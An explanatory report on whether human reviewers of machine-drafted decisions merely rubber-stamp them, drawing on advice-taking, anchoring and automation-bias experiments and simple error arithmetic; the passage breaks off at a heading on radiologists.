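# Algorithm aversion, advice discounting and selective adherence as evidence against rubber-stamping

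## The rubber-stamp worry and the findings set against it

In human review of machine output, a machine prepares an answer and a person approves, changes or rejects it before it takes effect. The answer may be a decision on a benefits claim, a risk score for a defendant, a diagnosis or a letter to a patient. In this report, the *draft* is the machine's answer, and the *reviewer* is the person who sees it and is responsible for the final answer.

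Governments rely heavily on human oversight of algorithms. Green (2021) surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input.

The worry is that reviewers will sign whatever they are given. A caseworker might read the first lines of a draft refusal and approve it, and a doctor might do the same with a drafted reply between two appointments. Anyone who later looks at the file will take the signature as proof that a professional judged the case, even though the reviewer barely considered it.

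Regulators already describe cases like this. Under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision counts as solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, examined employers' use of automated recruitment tools and found that most employers believed a human was deciding. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a manager whose software sorts candidates into green, amber and red. The manager has been trained to review every score but in practice reads the green files and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classes those rejections as rubber-stamped. The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026) puts more weight on the confirmation itself. It treats human review as "satisfied" when a responsible person confirms that the output is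 correct, appropriate and something they will stand behind. The document also asks for sufficient review, but a person can give that confirmation sincerely and be wrong.

### Why a competent person might sign a wrong draft

Psychologists have described two effects that make the worry plausible. *Anchoring* is the pull of a previously seen value or text on a later judgment. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman introduced the idea in 1974, with experiments in which even an irrelevant number drew people's estimates towards it. *Automation bias* is deference to an automated aid despite available contrary evidence. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring, takes its formal definition from Mosier and colleagues. The definition covers commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong instruction from the aid, and omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the aid raised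 no alarm.

Some researchers treat anchoring as a facet of automation bias, but the two call for different remedies. More time or vigilance might help with automation bias, which is largely a failure to check the advice, but anchoring can affect even people who check carefully.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act names automation bias and requires that the overseers of high-risk systems be able to stay alert to it. These duties do not yet apply to most such systems, because legislators have postponed the main group of high-risk obligations from August 2026 to December 2027 (*Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, 2026).

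The review *Augmentation or erosion?* singles out an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate of the effect's size. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category on the standard breast-imaging scale. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82% and 46% correctly. The suggestions were staged, so this is evidence of how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from a new AI product, not of how they respond to a deployed tool.

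### Three findings offered in reply

Against this stand three bodies of experiments.

- People who have already made an estimate of their own give advice too little weight, moving on average only about 30% of the way towards it (*egocentric discounting*).
- People who see an algorithm err tend to abandon it for a human forecaster, even when the algorithm is the more accurate of the two (*algorithm aversion*).
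- People follow a recommendation more readily when it fits a stereotype or something they already believe, a pattern that Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, call *selective adherence*.

Algorithm aversion, advice discounting and selective adherence each describe people who do not simply approve the drafts they review. These findings do not establish that reviewers are an effective safeguard, because they do not show that the drafts people resist are the ones with errors.

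### Counting the errors

*Rubber-stamping* means approving drafts whatever their quality, so final accuracy equals the accuracy of the drafts. An *override* is a final answer that differs from the draft, whether the draft was right or wrong. A reviewer can fail in two ways. In a *missed error*, a wrong draft still leads to a wrong final answer. In a *wrongful override*, the reviewer replaces a correct draft with a wrong answer.

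Four quantities are enough:

- $a$ is the share of drafts that are right.
- $p$ is the chance of a right final answer when the draft is right.
- $q$ is the chance of a right final answer when the draft is wrong.
- $b$ is the reviewer's accuracy with no draft at all.

Final accuracy is then

$$a\,p + (1-a)\,q.$$

A rubber stamp has $p = 1$ and $q = 0$, which leaves exactly $a$.

In an invented example with 1,000 cases, $a = 0.85$, $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.1$, the machine gets 850 drafts right and 150 wrong. The reviewer wrongly overrides 85 of the right drafts and corrects 15 of the wrong ones. That leaves 135 missed errors and 85 wrongful overrides, or 220 errors in all. A rubber stamp would have made 150, so the people whose cases are at stake would be better off with one, even though this reviewer is plainly not rubber-stamping.

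A reviewer makes fewer mistakes than rubber-stamping would only by correcting more wrong drafts than they spoil right ones, that is, when $(1-a)\,q > a\,(1-p)$. With the numbers above, $q$ would have to exceed 0.57. The condition gets harder to meet as the drafts improve. If 95% of drafts are right, a reviewer who catches every error but still spoils one right draft in ten leaves 95 mistakes per 1,000 drafts, compared with 50 from rubber-stamping.

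### Overriding is not catching

The reviewer in the example overrides 10% of drafts. Suppose each case has only two possible answers, grant or refuse, so that overriding a wrong draft always puts it right. Three reviewers can then share that 10% override rate and produce very different results:

| Reviewer | Right drafts overridden | Wrong drafts overridden | Catch rate ($q$) | Final errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
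| Rubber stamp | 0 | 0 | 0% | 150 |
| Overrides right and wrong drafts equally often | 85 | 15 | 10% | 220 |
| Overrides only wrong drafts | 0 | 100 | 67% | 50 |
| Overrides only right drafts | 100 | 0 | 0% | 250 |

The override rate can therefore differ from the catch rate. Both are 10% in the second row because overrides there are unrelated to whether a draft is bad. The gap can widen further when a case has more than two possible answers, since a reviewer may replace one wrong answer with another.

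Critics cannot treat a high approval rate as proof of rubber-stamping either, because a flawless reviewer of these drafts would approve 85% of them. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) make the same point about the research literature, that agreement with an AI system does not show when people were right. This also applies to text. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), 53% of the plans that people submitted after asking for generated advice were more than 80% similar to it, compared with 5% when they had declined the advice. People who asked for advice borrowed heavily from it, but whether that was a mistake depends on how good the advice was.

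Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, distinguished between the two kinds of error. They asked 2,784 people to check draft emissions figures that were presented as an AI's extractions from company reports but were written by the researchers. Participants correctly accepted or rejected drafts in 66% to 68% of cases, depending on whether they had to type in a corrected value after rejecting one. Four of the seven scored drafts were wrong, so someone who approved everything would have scored 43%. Participants therefore did better than they would have by approving everything, but the drafts were far worse than any office would knowingly put into use.

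They caught some kinds of error more often than others, flagging 82% of misspelt or invented figures, about 77% of figures copied from the wrong cell, and only 31% of figures that broke the definitions in the instructions. One correct draft looked wrong to anyone who did not know a technical distinction between two ways of counting emissions, and only 21% of answers on it were right. People who had the extra work of typing in a corrected value rejected fewer drafts, but their reviews were no less accurate overall. They missed more errors but made fewer wrongful overrides, and their accuracy was slightly higher in the raw comparison and no different once the researchers added controls.

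Participants who were sceptical of AI were more accurate in this experiment because they missed fewer errors, although they also rejected more correct drafts. Scepticism helps when four in seven drafts are wrong, but it might not help at $a = 0.85$, and we can't tell from this experiment whether it would.

Visible effort is no better a proxy for effective oversight than overriding is. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an AI agent that wrote code. They tested the code and looked at its results, but their checks did not turn up the evidence they needed to notice a hidden fault. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although their detection of defects varied a lot.

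Regulators' tools also differ in what they measure. The ICO's *Human review* tells organisations to log every override with its reasons. This log gives the override rate, but it gives $p$ and $q$ only if someone later establishes which drafts were right. The guidance also lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as an option. An exercise that plants known errors among ordinary drafts comes much closer to measuring $q$.

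### Two claims that often travel together

A handful of overrides is enough to show that reviewers do not always agree with the machine, but showing that they catch errors requires a high $q$. People often offer evidence for the first claim as though it supported the second.

Showing that drafts do no harm through anchoring also requires comparing $q$ with $b$. If $q$ is lower than $b$, the wrong drafts have led the reviewer into errors they would not have made alone. Both must be measured on the same cases. Files that the machine gets wrong may be hard for people too, so using an average $b$ over all files would make anchoring look worse than it is.

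The level of $q$ does not show whether drafts harm reviewers' performance. Suppose reviewers solve 40% of the cases the machine gets wrong, whether or not they see its draft. The draft does them no harm, but they miss 60% of the errors. Now suppose they solve 90% of these cases alone and 70% with the draft. They still catch most errors, but anchoring has lowered their success rate by 20 percentage points.

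If the reviewer records a judgment before seeing the draft, one can watch this happen case by case. The authors of *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sort such cases by whether the first judgment and the advice were right. When the advice is wrong and the first judgment right, the person either holds on (correct self-reliance) or gives way (over-reliance). Write $s$ for the share who hold on, and $r$ for the share of those wrong at first who reach the right answer despite a wrong draft. Then

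$$q = b\,s + (1-b)\,r.$$

A wrong draft rarely helps anyone find the right answer, so $r$ is usually small. When $r$ is small, $q$ can barely exceed $b$, and it matches $b$ only if almost nobody defers to the draft.

Some people do give way to wrong AI advice. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 trained pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate beside each image. Wrong advice overturned correct initial judgments at a rate of about 7%, within the 6% to 11% found in earlier medical studies. Overall performance still rose, since correct advice can raise accuracy by more than wrong advice lowers it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* gives a figure of 45.5% from an experiment in which 40 clinicians read knee scans, but this is the share of their AI-assisted errors that came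 from automation bias, which can be large even when few judgments are overturned.

### What would refute the worry

Reviewers would refute the worry if, under an ordinary caseload, they corrected most wrong drafts, did at least as well on those cases as comparable people who saw no draft, and left right drafts mostly alone. Green reports a finding in this direction, that staff who screened child-welfare calls in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the errors in an algorithm's risk scores. He presents it as an exception. On his reading of the evidence up to 2021, people typically make the wrong decision about when to depart from an algorithm.

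Evidence that reviewers override algorithms often but badly would change the worry about human review, not remove it. According to Green, US judges regularly depart from risk scores, often to detain defendants whom the algorithm would have released. These judges are not rubber-stamping, but this kind of review adds human errors to the machine's, so the remedy cannot simply be to urge reviewers to disagree more.

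If adherence is selective, so that reviewers challenge a harsh draft about someone they find sympathetic but sign one that fits a stereotype, then $q$ is high for some people and close to zero for others. An average over all cases would hide this, so a study has to report $p$ and $q$ for each group.

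## People give advice too little weight: the Yaniv and Kleinberger experiments

Most of the evidence that people underuse advice comes from experiments in which one person sees another person's guess. Psychologists call the usual design the *judge-advisor* procedure. The participant, or judge, first answers a question alone, usually with a number. The judge then sees an advisor's answer and answers again, and can repeat the first answer, copy the advice or choose something in between. Many experimenters pay a bonus for accuracy to give participants a reason to use good advice.

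The three numbers yield the *weight of advice*:

$$w = \frac{\text{final} - \text{first}}{\text{advice} - \text{first}}$$

Suppose someone guesses that a parcel weighs 150 grams, hears 163 from an advisor and settles on 155. They have moved 5 grams out of a possible 13, so $w = 5/13 \approx 0.38$. The scale runs from 0 for ignoring the advice to 1 for adopting it.

The formula does not include the parcel's true weight, so $w$ measures only the advice's influence. The advice helped if the parcel weighs 160 grams and did harm if it weighs 145 grams, but $w$ is 0.38 in both cases.

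To call a weight "too low", one needs to know how accurate the judge and the advisor are. If their errors are independent and neither leans systematically high or low, the best weight is

$$w^* = \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2},$$

where $\sigma_1$ is the typical size of the judge's error and $\sigma_2$ that of the advisor's. Two equally accurate people should meet halfway, at 0.5. An advisor whose errors are half as large as the judge's deserves 0.8, and one whose errors are twice as large deserves 0.2. Egocentric discounting means giving advice less than this.

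### Guessing the dates of historical events

In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) measured how much weight people gave advice in three studies and their willingness to pay for it in a fourth. In the first study, participants saw the correct answer after each revised estimate, so they could track their own and their advisors' accuracy. They gave good advice more weight than poor advice, but they discounted both.

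Advisors gained reputations quickly, and Yaniv and Kleinberger concluded that an advisor may lose a good reputation more easily than gain one. They connected this with the negativity effect, the tendency for bad information about someone to count for more than good information. If a reviewer of drafts came to distrust a source in this way after a bad error, they might discount its next correct draft as well as its next wrong one.

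Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, ran a close variant of that first study without the feedback. Thirty undergraduates estimated the dates of 15 events from the last 300 years. They then saw each question again, along with their own answer and an estimate the computer had drawn at random from 50 earlier answers by other people. They earned a small bonus for every final estimate more accurate than average.

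In the sample question, the participant has guessed that the Suez Canal opened in 1905, and "advisor K" has guessed 1830. The canal opened in 1869, so the participant's guess is 36 years too late and the advice is 39 years too early. Giving the advice a weight of 0.48 would produce the right year.

The average weight in the study was 0.27, which would give an answer of about 1885 to the Suez question, 16 years off. Of the 30 participants, 28 had an average weight below 0.5, although the advisors were slightly more accurate, with a mean error of about 50 years compared with the participants' 56. Yaniv also used the true dates to calculate the best weight for each answer, and these weights averaged 0.44.

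This discounting made people's answers only slightly less accurate. Advice cut the mean error from 56.2 years to 44.8. Yaniv recalculated the answers with 0.17 added to every weight, to close the gap between 0.27 and 0.44. The error fell by only another 3% to 6%, which was not statistically significant. He concluded that considering a second opinion at all matters more than weighting it exactly.

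The arithmetic of averaging explains why. When the judge and advisor are equally accurate, giving the advice a weight of 0.3 cuts the judge's typical (root-mean-square) error by 24%, and the ideal weight of 0.5 cuts it by 29%, so discounting does little harm. The loss is much larger when the advisor is far better than the judge. If the advisor's errors are half the size of the judge's, a weight of 0.3 cuts the error by 28%, but the ideal weight of 0.8 would cut it by 55%. An office that buys a drafting tool presumably believes it is in the second situation.

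### How large the discount is

Other experimenters found similar weights. Yaniv reports that in a study by Harvey and Fischer (1997), participants learned to make estimates from a set of cues and moved 20% to 30% of the way towards an advisor's estimate. He also cites Lim and O'Connor (1995), whose participants combined their own forecasts with statistical ones and gave their own about double the weight. This suggests that people discount statistical advice as well as human advice, though later studies of algorithmic advice make this less clear.

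The best pooled estimate of the mean weight people give advice is 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.42), higher than the usual figure of about 30%. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) calculated it from 346 results in 129 datasets, with 17,296 participants. The average excludes most of Yaniv and Kleinberger's original studies because the meta-analysts could not obtain the data for studies 2 to 4.

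The true mean may be somewhat lower than 0.39. Bailey and colleagues found signs that studies with low weights were missing from the published literature. Researchers also tend to score a participant who moves away from the advice as 0 rather than a negative number, which raises the average.

The variation in weight matters more than the mean. Participants gave advice a weight of 0.48 when the experimenter presented the advisor as good, 0.37 when the description was neutral and 0.32 when it suggested a poor advisor, though the last two did not differ reliably. When participants knew nothing useful about the advisor, they moved 35% of the way towards the advice on questions with a definite answer, such as the number of coins in a jar, and 55% on subjective or uncertain ones, such as a share price forecast.

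Both conditions are common in offices that review drafts. Managers tend to tell reviewers that a tool is accurate, and many of the judgments in a file, such as whether an applicant's account is credible, have no answer to look up. So a reviewer would probably give a draft more weight than the students in Yaniv's experiments gave a stranger's guess about the Suez Canal.

Bailey and colleagues also conclude that people respond to how accurate they believe advice is, not to how accurate it actually is. That would be bad news for human review, but the evidence is weak. The researchers could establish the accuracy of the advice for only 35% of their results, so they left actual accuracy out of the model they based this conclusion on.

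### People who choose and people who average

Different responses to advice can produce the same mean weight. The mean is 0.3 if 100 people each move 30% of the way towards the advice, but also if 30 of them adopt it completely and 70 ignore it.

Soll and Larrick (2009) found that people sometimes choose one of the two estimates and sometimes average them. In their model, the better strategy depends on how likely the judge is to identify the more accurate person, how much the two people differ in accuracy, and how much their errors overlap. To their surprise, averaging was the more effective strategy. Unlike choosing, it works even when the judge can't tell who is right, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

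Yaniv's data show the same spread. When he sorted all 450 answers by the weight given to the advice, 58% fell between 0 and 0.3, 20% between 0.4 and 0.6, and 22% at 0.7 or above. So participants moved most or all of the way to an unknown fellow student's guess in more than a fifth of their answers, even though researchers cite the study as evidence that people resist advice.

An average weight of 0.3 on advice can arise in two ways, which have quite different consequences for human review when the advice is badly wrong. If everyone moves 30% of the way toward the advice, everyone takes on 30% of the error. If 30 people out of 100 adopt the advice whole and the rest ignore it, those 30 have rubber-stamped it and the other 70 are unaffected.

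Many drafts also leave no room for compromise. A caseworker who must either grant or refuse a claim cannot move 30% of the way towards refusing it, so an average weight can only describe how often reviewers side with the draft.

### Why people hold on to their first answer

Yaniv's preferred explanation is that people know why they gave their own answer but not why the advisor gave theirs. Someone who dates the Suez Canal to 1905 may remember a photograph or a school lesson, but sees only the advisor's answer of 1830, without the reasons for it. If people weigh opinions by the evidence they can recall, they will usually give more weight to their own.

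If this account is right, people who know more should discount advice more, since they can recall more evidence for their own view. In the 30-person study, the more accurate half gave advice a weight of 0.20 and the less accurate half 0.33. *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* (2011) reports a result that also fits. Participants often ignored advice when they revised their own estimate, but averaged when they combined two other people's estimates, even though they received identical feedback about past accuracy. People can evidently combine opinions sensibly, but do so less when one of the opinions is their own.

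Overconfidence is another possible explanation for the discounting, and Yaniv accepts that it plays a part, because people overestimate how likely they are to be right. But he argues that a general belief in one's own superiority would not explain why participants adjusted the weight they gave advice according to their own knowledge and the quality of the advice. He also doubts that they were defending a public commitment, since they typed their answers privately and did not have to justify them.

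Another explanation, from a comment in the online discussion *Decision-making for a social world*, is that other people can mislead us for their own ends, whereas our own perception and memory have no motive to. Evolution might therefore have favoured some caution towards anything other people tell us.

The thesis chapter *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* uses a similar idea to object to calling discounting a mistake. It accepts that participants would earn more in these experiments if they took more advice, but argues that trusting too easily outside the laboratory can do serious harm, so a habit that loses a few shekels in a quiz may be sound on the whole. Another chapter, *Context of advice*, adds that the correct weight is often uncertain, and that researcher and participant may reasonably disagree about it.

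The objection defends the participants' rationality well, but it gives less support to the claim that human review is safe. Caution towards strangers is useful because they may have an interest in deceiving us, and a reviewer may not suspect the employer's own approved software of this. If people discount advice partly because they suspect the adviser's motives, that part of the discount could disappear when the draft comes from such software.

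### Advice that is far from the first answer

A reviewer who discounted only wild advice would be doing something close to catching errors. Yaniv tested the effect of distance in two further studies. In one, 48 people answered 24 questions about dates and received real estimates by other people that were near their own answer, at a middle distance or far away (on average 24, 50 and 94 years). In the other, the computer produced advice for 76 people by adding a number of years to their first answer or subtracting it. He split each group into a more and a less knowledgeable half by the accuracy of their first answers. The mean weights were:

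| Advice and participants | Near | Middle | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other people's estimates, more knowledgeable half | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Other people's estimates, less knowledgeable half | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Computed advice, more knowledgeable half | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Computed advice, less knowledgeable half | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

People who knew the subject gave less weight to advice that was far from their own answer. The less knowledgeable half showed no such pattern with real estimates, and moved about halfway toward the advice even when it was some 94 years from their answer. Yaniv suggests that knowledgeable people conclude the advisor must be wrong, while people who know less doubt themselves. *Using advice from multiple sources to revise and improve judgments* reports a related effect in which people who receive two, four or eight opinions at once heavily discount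 the ones furthest from their own.

The knowledgeable half gave distant advice less weight, but it still moved their estimates further. Multiplying the average weights by the average distances suggests they moved roughly 8 years for near advice, 14 for intermediate advice and 16 for far advice.

Distance from one's own answer is also a poor test for error, because it works only if that answer is good. If someone's first answer is badly wrong, correct advice will be far from it. A draft with a small but important error, such as a payment calculated from last year's rate, would pass the test because it would be close to the person's own answer.

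The study with computed advice comes closest to testing whether people can tell good advice from bad, because half of the advice pointed towards the true date and half pointed away from it. Participants gave the helpful advice more weight, and the difference was small but statistically significant. Averaged over both halves and all three distances, the weights were about 0.34 for advice that pointed towards the truth and 0.28 for advice that pointed away from it. Participants had some sense of when they were being misled, but on average they still moved more than a quarter of the way towards the misleading advice.

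### Influence that the weight of advice misses

The formula treats the first answer as the judge's own, but after a few rounds with an advisor, earlier advice may have influenced it. In *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*, Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025) looked at whether advice on one question changes people's first answers to later ones.

In Yaniv and Kleinberger's first experiment, 189 students estimated distances between European capitals. After 10 practice questions, some received advice on each of 20 further questions and others received none. The groups started out about equally accurate. On the 20 further questions, students in the advice groups gave a first answer before seeing the advice. These first answers were wrong by 49% on average for students who kept the same advisor and 46% for those whose advisor changed each time, compared with 70% for students who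 received no advice.

Revising the answer after seeing the advice reduced error by only about 5 more percentage points, out of a total advantage of 28. The researchers therefore attribute roughly 83% of the benefit to learning. This estimate is imprecise because accuracy varied greatly within the no-advice group, but two more experiments gave similar results. In all three, learning accounted for at least three-quarters of the benefit wherever advice helped. Participants had probably picked up the advisor's general sense of scale and corrected their own.

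So an advisor can have a large influence even when the weight of advice is low. A person who has absorbed an advisor's habits starts each new question closer to the advisor's answer, and the formula measures only how they revise their initial estimate after seeing the advice.

Something similar could happen to a reviewer who reads hundreds of drafts from the same system and comes to expect what it produces. In these experiments, learning mostly helped. People advised by the worst of 61 earlier participants did not become significantly less accurate in their first answers than people without advice, and people advised by the worst of 76 did not get significantly worse than they had been during practice. But Schultze and colleagues did not test an advisor who was reliable on most questions and consistently wrong about one kind, the pattern an office should worry about most. A reviewer who had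 learned from such a system might make the same mistakes even when judging a case alone.

### A reviewer who starts from the draft

In the judge-advisor procedure, the judge gives an estimate before seeing the advice. Weight of advice is calculated from that first estimate, so it cannot be measured in ordinary draft review, where the reviewer sees a draft letter or proposed decision before giving any answer.

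If Yaniv is right, people discount advice because they already have their own answer and reasons for it. A reviewer who starts by reading the draft may have neither, and may form reasons while reading the file with the draft's interpretation already in mind.

Some direct evidence suggests that forming an answer first affects how people use advice. *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions* reports three studies in which people used others' opinions to estimate the calories in foods. Some could form their own estimate beforehand, while others had to suspend judgment. Those who suspended judgment were less egocentric and more accurate. Their openness helped because the opinions were useful, but the same openness to a wrong draft would lead people to miss its errors. Koehler and Beauregard (2006), in *Illusion of Confirmation from Exposure to Another's Hypothesis*, also found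 that seeing an advisor's estimate first shifted what people believed was their independent view, apparently without their noticing.

These experiments apply even less directly to written drafts because, as Yaniv notes, verbal advice does not lend itself to this kind of weighting. A reviewer can change half the sentences in a letter and still leave in the one false statement.

The discounting experiments are relevant to offices that make reviewers record a judgment before they see the draft. These reviewers would probably often stick to their own answer, and they would catch errors that way, but the office would not necessarily make fewer mistakes.

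In a variation on the earlier example of 1,000 cases, 85% of drafts are still right, but the reviewer decides each case before seeing the draft. These initial decisions are right in 70% of cases, whether or not the draft is right, and the reviewer switches to the draft's answer in 30% of disagreements.

- The reviewer first disagrees with 255 correct drafts, accepts about 77 of them and wrongly overrides the other 178 or so.
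- Of the 150 wrong drafts, the reviewer first disagrees with 105 and holds firm on about 74. The other 76 or so become missed errors.

This reviewer catches almost half of the machine's errors, but the office still gets about 255 cases wrong, compared with 150 if it approved every draft unchanged. To get down to 150, even a reviewer who never gave in to a wrong draft would have to accept about 59% of the correct drafts they first disagreed with. That reviewer would have to be much better at telling good advice from bad than Yaniv's participants, who gave helpful advice a weight of 0.34 and misleading advice a weight of 0.28.

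## Useless advice still moves people, and order matters: the Göttingen experiments

Yaniv's participants had reason to listen to their advisors, who were slightly more accurate than they were. Thomas Schultze, a psychologist at the University of Göttingen, found in his doctoral dissertation, and later with two colleagues, that people could not completely ignore even worthless advice, which should be easier to dismiss than useful advice if people resist advice out of habit.

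### Numbers that people knew to be worthless

In the dissertation *Die Übernutzung nicht valider Ratschläge* ("The overuse of invalid advice"), Schultze (2010) gave participants numbers that a computer had supposedly generated at random and told them that the numbers had no validity. Participants made heavy use of advice from supposedly competent advisors, but the random numbers still had some influence on them.

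Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2017) then ran four experiments in the judge-advisor format, reported in *On the inability to ignore useless advice*. They presented the advice as useless, but judges still shifted their estimates systematically towards it.

The shift remained after the researchers controlled for how much judges intentionally used the advice. This control was needed because a judge might suspect that the "useless" number contains some information and decide to give it a little weight. The researchers attribute the shift to anchoring, which would mean that a number can influence someone who has already decided to disregard it. They also found that the strength of this influence did not depend on the quality of the advice.

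A person's movement towards advice can be divided into two parts. One is deliberate and is larger when the person thinks better of the advisor. The other comes from simply having seen the number, and is about the same for good and bad advisors. A notice that a draft "may contain errors" can reduce the deliberate part, but these experiments give little reason to expect it to remove the effect of seeing the number.

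Irrelevant numbers influence trained professionals too. *The Impact of Cognitive Biases on Professionals' Decision-Making* describes an experiment in which courtroom judges read about a serious personal injury and estimated the damages they would award. Half of them first ruled on a motion to dismiss the case for failing to reach the $75,000 minimum for a federal court. Those judges awarded $882,000 on average, 29% less than the $1,249,000 awarded by judges who had not ruled on the motion. The minimum determines which cases a federal court may hear and has no bearing on what the plaintiff had lost.

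### How people can underuse good advice and overuse bad advice

Underuse and overuse of advice both follow if the weight people give to advice varies less than its quality does. Fiedler, Hütter and colleagues (2019), in *Metacognitive myopia and the overutilization of misleading advice*, nevertheless call overuse an "opposite and more radical source of irrational advice taking".

Take someone who estimates distances between cities and is typically wrong by 200 km, and who always moves 30% of the way towards any advice. One advisor is typically wrong by 100 km. The other "advisor" is a random number, typically 800 km from the truth. If the errors are unrelated and the person's own errors average out to zero, the results are:

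| Source of advice | Error with a weight of 0.3 | Best weight | Error with the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good advisor | 143 km | 0.8 | 89 km |
| Random number | 278 km | 0.06 | 194 km |

This person gets only about half of the available gain from the good advisor, and the same habit makes them less accurate with the random number than they would have been alone. Someone who ignores good advice is left with only their own error, but someone who moves 30% of the way towards a wild number takes on 30% of its error, however large that is.

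People seem to adjust their weights in the right direction but not far enough. Bailey and colleagues found average weights of 0.32 for advisors described as poor and 0.48 for those described as good, which differ much less than the best weights in the example above, 0.06 and 0.8. The comparison is loose, because a poor advisor is usually better than a random number. With machine advice, some people may hardly adjust at all, since *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* attributes people's behaviour to a rule that gives fixed shares to their own estimate and the machine's.

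Weighting advice by ability is worth trying even for someone who is unsure how good the advisor is. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, mathematically compared three strategies: weighting each estimate by ability, averaging the two, and choosing one of them. Weighting outperformed the other strategies over a sizeable range of conditions, even when the judge misperceived how much their own ability differed from the advisor's.

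This limits what the discounting experiments can show about reviewers. *Context of advice* points out that the advisor in these experiments usually performs at least as well as the judge. Researchers who mostly offer decent advice will mostly find that people use too little of it. The same people might give too much weight to bad drafts, which reviewers are there to stop.

### When moving towards advice is the right inference

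Moving towards advice is not necessarily a mistake. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, argues that researchers often label reasonable inferences as biases. His example is two 2022 experiments by Rastogi and colleagues, in which online workers predicted whether students would pass a class. The researchers told the workers that an AI model was 85% accurate and gave them 15 practice cases chosen to match that figure. In the first experiment, they then reversed eight of the model's predictions, which left it right on only 58% of the test cases. In the second, they used a weakened model that was right about 60% of the time.

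In the second experiment, workers who saw no AI prediction did better than the others on the cases the AI got wrong. Rastogi and colleagues took this as evidence of anchoring bias. Collins replies that any use of fallible advice will have this effect, and that workers could have avoided it only by ignoring a model they had good reason to trust.

The arithmetic supports him. Suppose a worker is right 60% of the time alone and makes mistakes unrelated to the AI's. If the AI really is 85% accurate, it will be right in 79% of their disagreements, so the worker should side with it. If it is 58% accurate, it will be right in 48% of them, and workers would do slightly better to keep their own answer. The workers behaved sensibly given the false information the researchers had provided.

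Collins also noticed that every condition that made workers less likely to follow wrong advice made them less likely to follow right advice too, so overall accuracy hardly changed. He thinks the more common problem is that people depart too far from the advice of a machine that is better than they are.

When $q$ is lower than $b$, reviewers correct fewer wrong drafts than they would have got right unaided. The wrong drafts have still done harm in those cases, but his argument implies that the reviewers may have been reasonable to trust the drafts. If so, telling reviewers to be more vigilant is the wrong remedy, and it would help more to give them the tool's true accuracy, preferably for each type of case.

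The argument does not cover advice that people know to be worthless. Collins himself accepts Tversky and Kahneman's demonstration, in which they spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65 and then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. People who saw 10 guessed 25% on average, and people who saw 65 guessed 45%, a difference that no inference justifies. The Göttingen experiments show the same effect with something presented as advice.

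One possible objection is that participants never quite believed the advice was useless. In his dissertation, Schultze attributes part of the overuse to participants misperceiving how valid the numbers were. He attributes the rest to how people test a number they have seen. They look for reasons why it might be right, which brings to mind knowledge that fits it. The best available answer to the objection is that the 2017 experiments controlled for intentional use, though that control depends on how well intention was measured.

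### Seeing the advice before forming a view

In the Göttingen experiments, people made their own estimate before seeing the advice, but most reviewers of drafts see the advice first. *Pushing away from representative advice* (Rader, Soll and Larrick, 2015) compared the two orders in five studies. People who saw the advice first were less likely to end up close to it than people who had already made an estimate, which is not what someone worried about rubber-stamping would predict.

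The Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice* describes two of the studies. In one, 605 people guessed the age of a person in a photograph and earned a small bonus if they came within three years. Half received advice before they saw the photograph, and the other half guessed first and could revise their guess after receiving the advice. The researchers presented the advice as another participant's answer, but it was the median of many people's guesses.

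People who saw the advice first had less confidence in it. They used it as a starting point and then settled on a slightly higher or lower number. Rader and colleagues call this the "push-away" effect, and found that these participants also judged the advice less favourably and searched for more cues themselves. People who guessed first and then heard a similar number felt confirmed and stayed close to that number.

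Even when people were "pushing away" from the advice, they still used it as their starting point. Someone who hears "40" and answers 43 has used the advice. The effect shows up only when comparing how many answers in each group land near the advised number.

When the advice is a median guess, it is usually close to the truth, so adjusting away from it tends to make the answer worse. In a second study, with 1,232 people, some participants instead received one of the highest or lowest estimates. They might be told, for example, that a man of 40 was 20 or 60. Those who saw this bad advice before guessing were right to adjust away from it, but they did not adjust enough. Those who guessed first tended to ignore advice that was very different from their guess, and they were more accurate whether the advice was good or bad.

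Participants who saw the advice first were therefore more critical of it but less accurate. They doubted the advice and looked for their own evidence, as an office hopes a reviewer will do, but they still moved too far from good advice and not far enough from bad advice. Both groups still did better overall than people who received no advice.

### Radiologists with the machine's answer first or second

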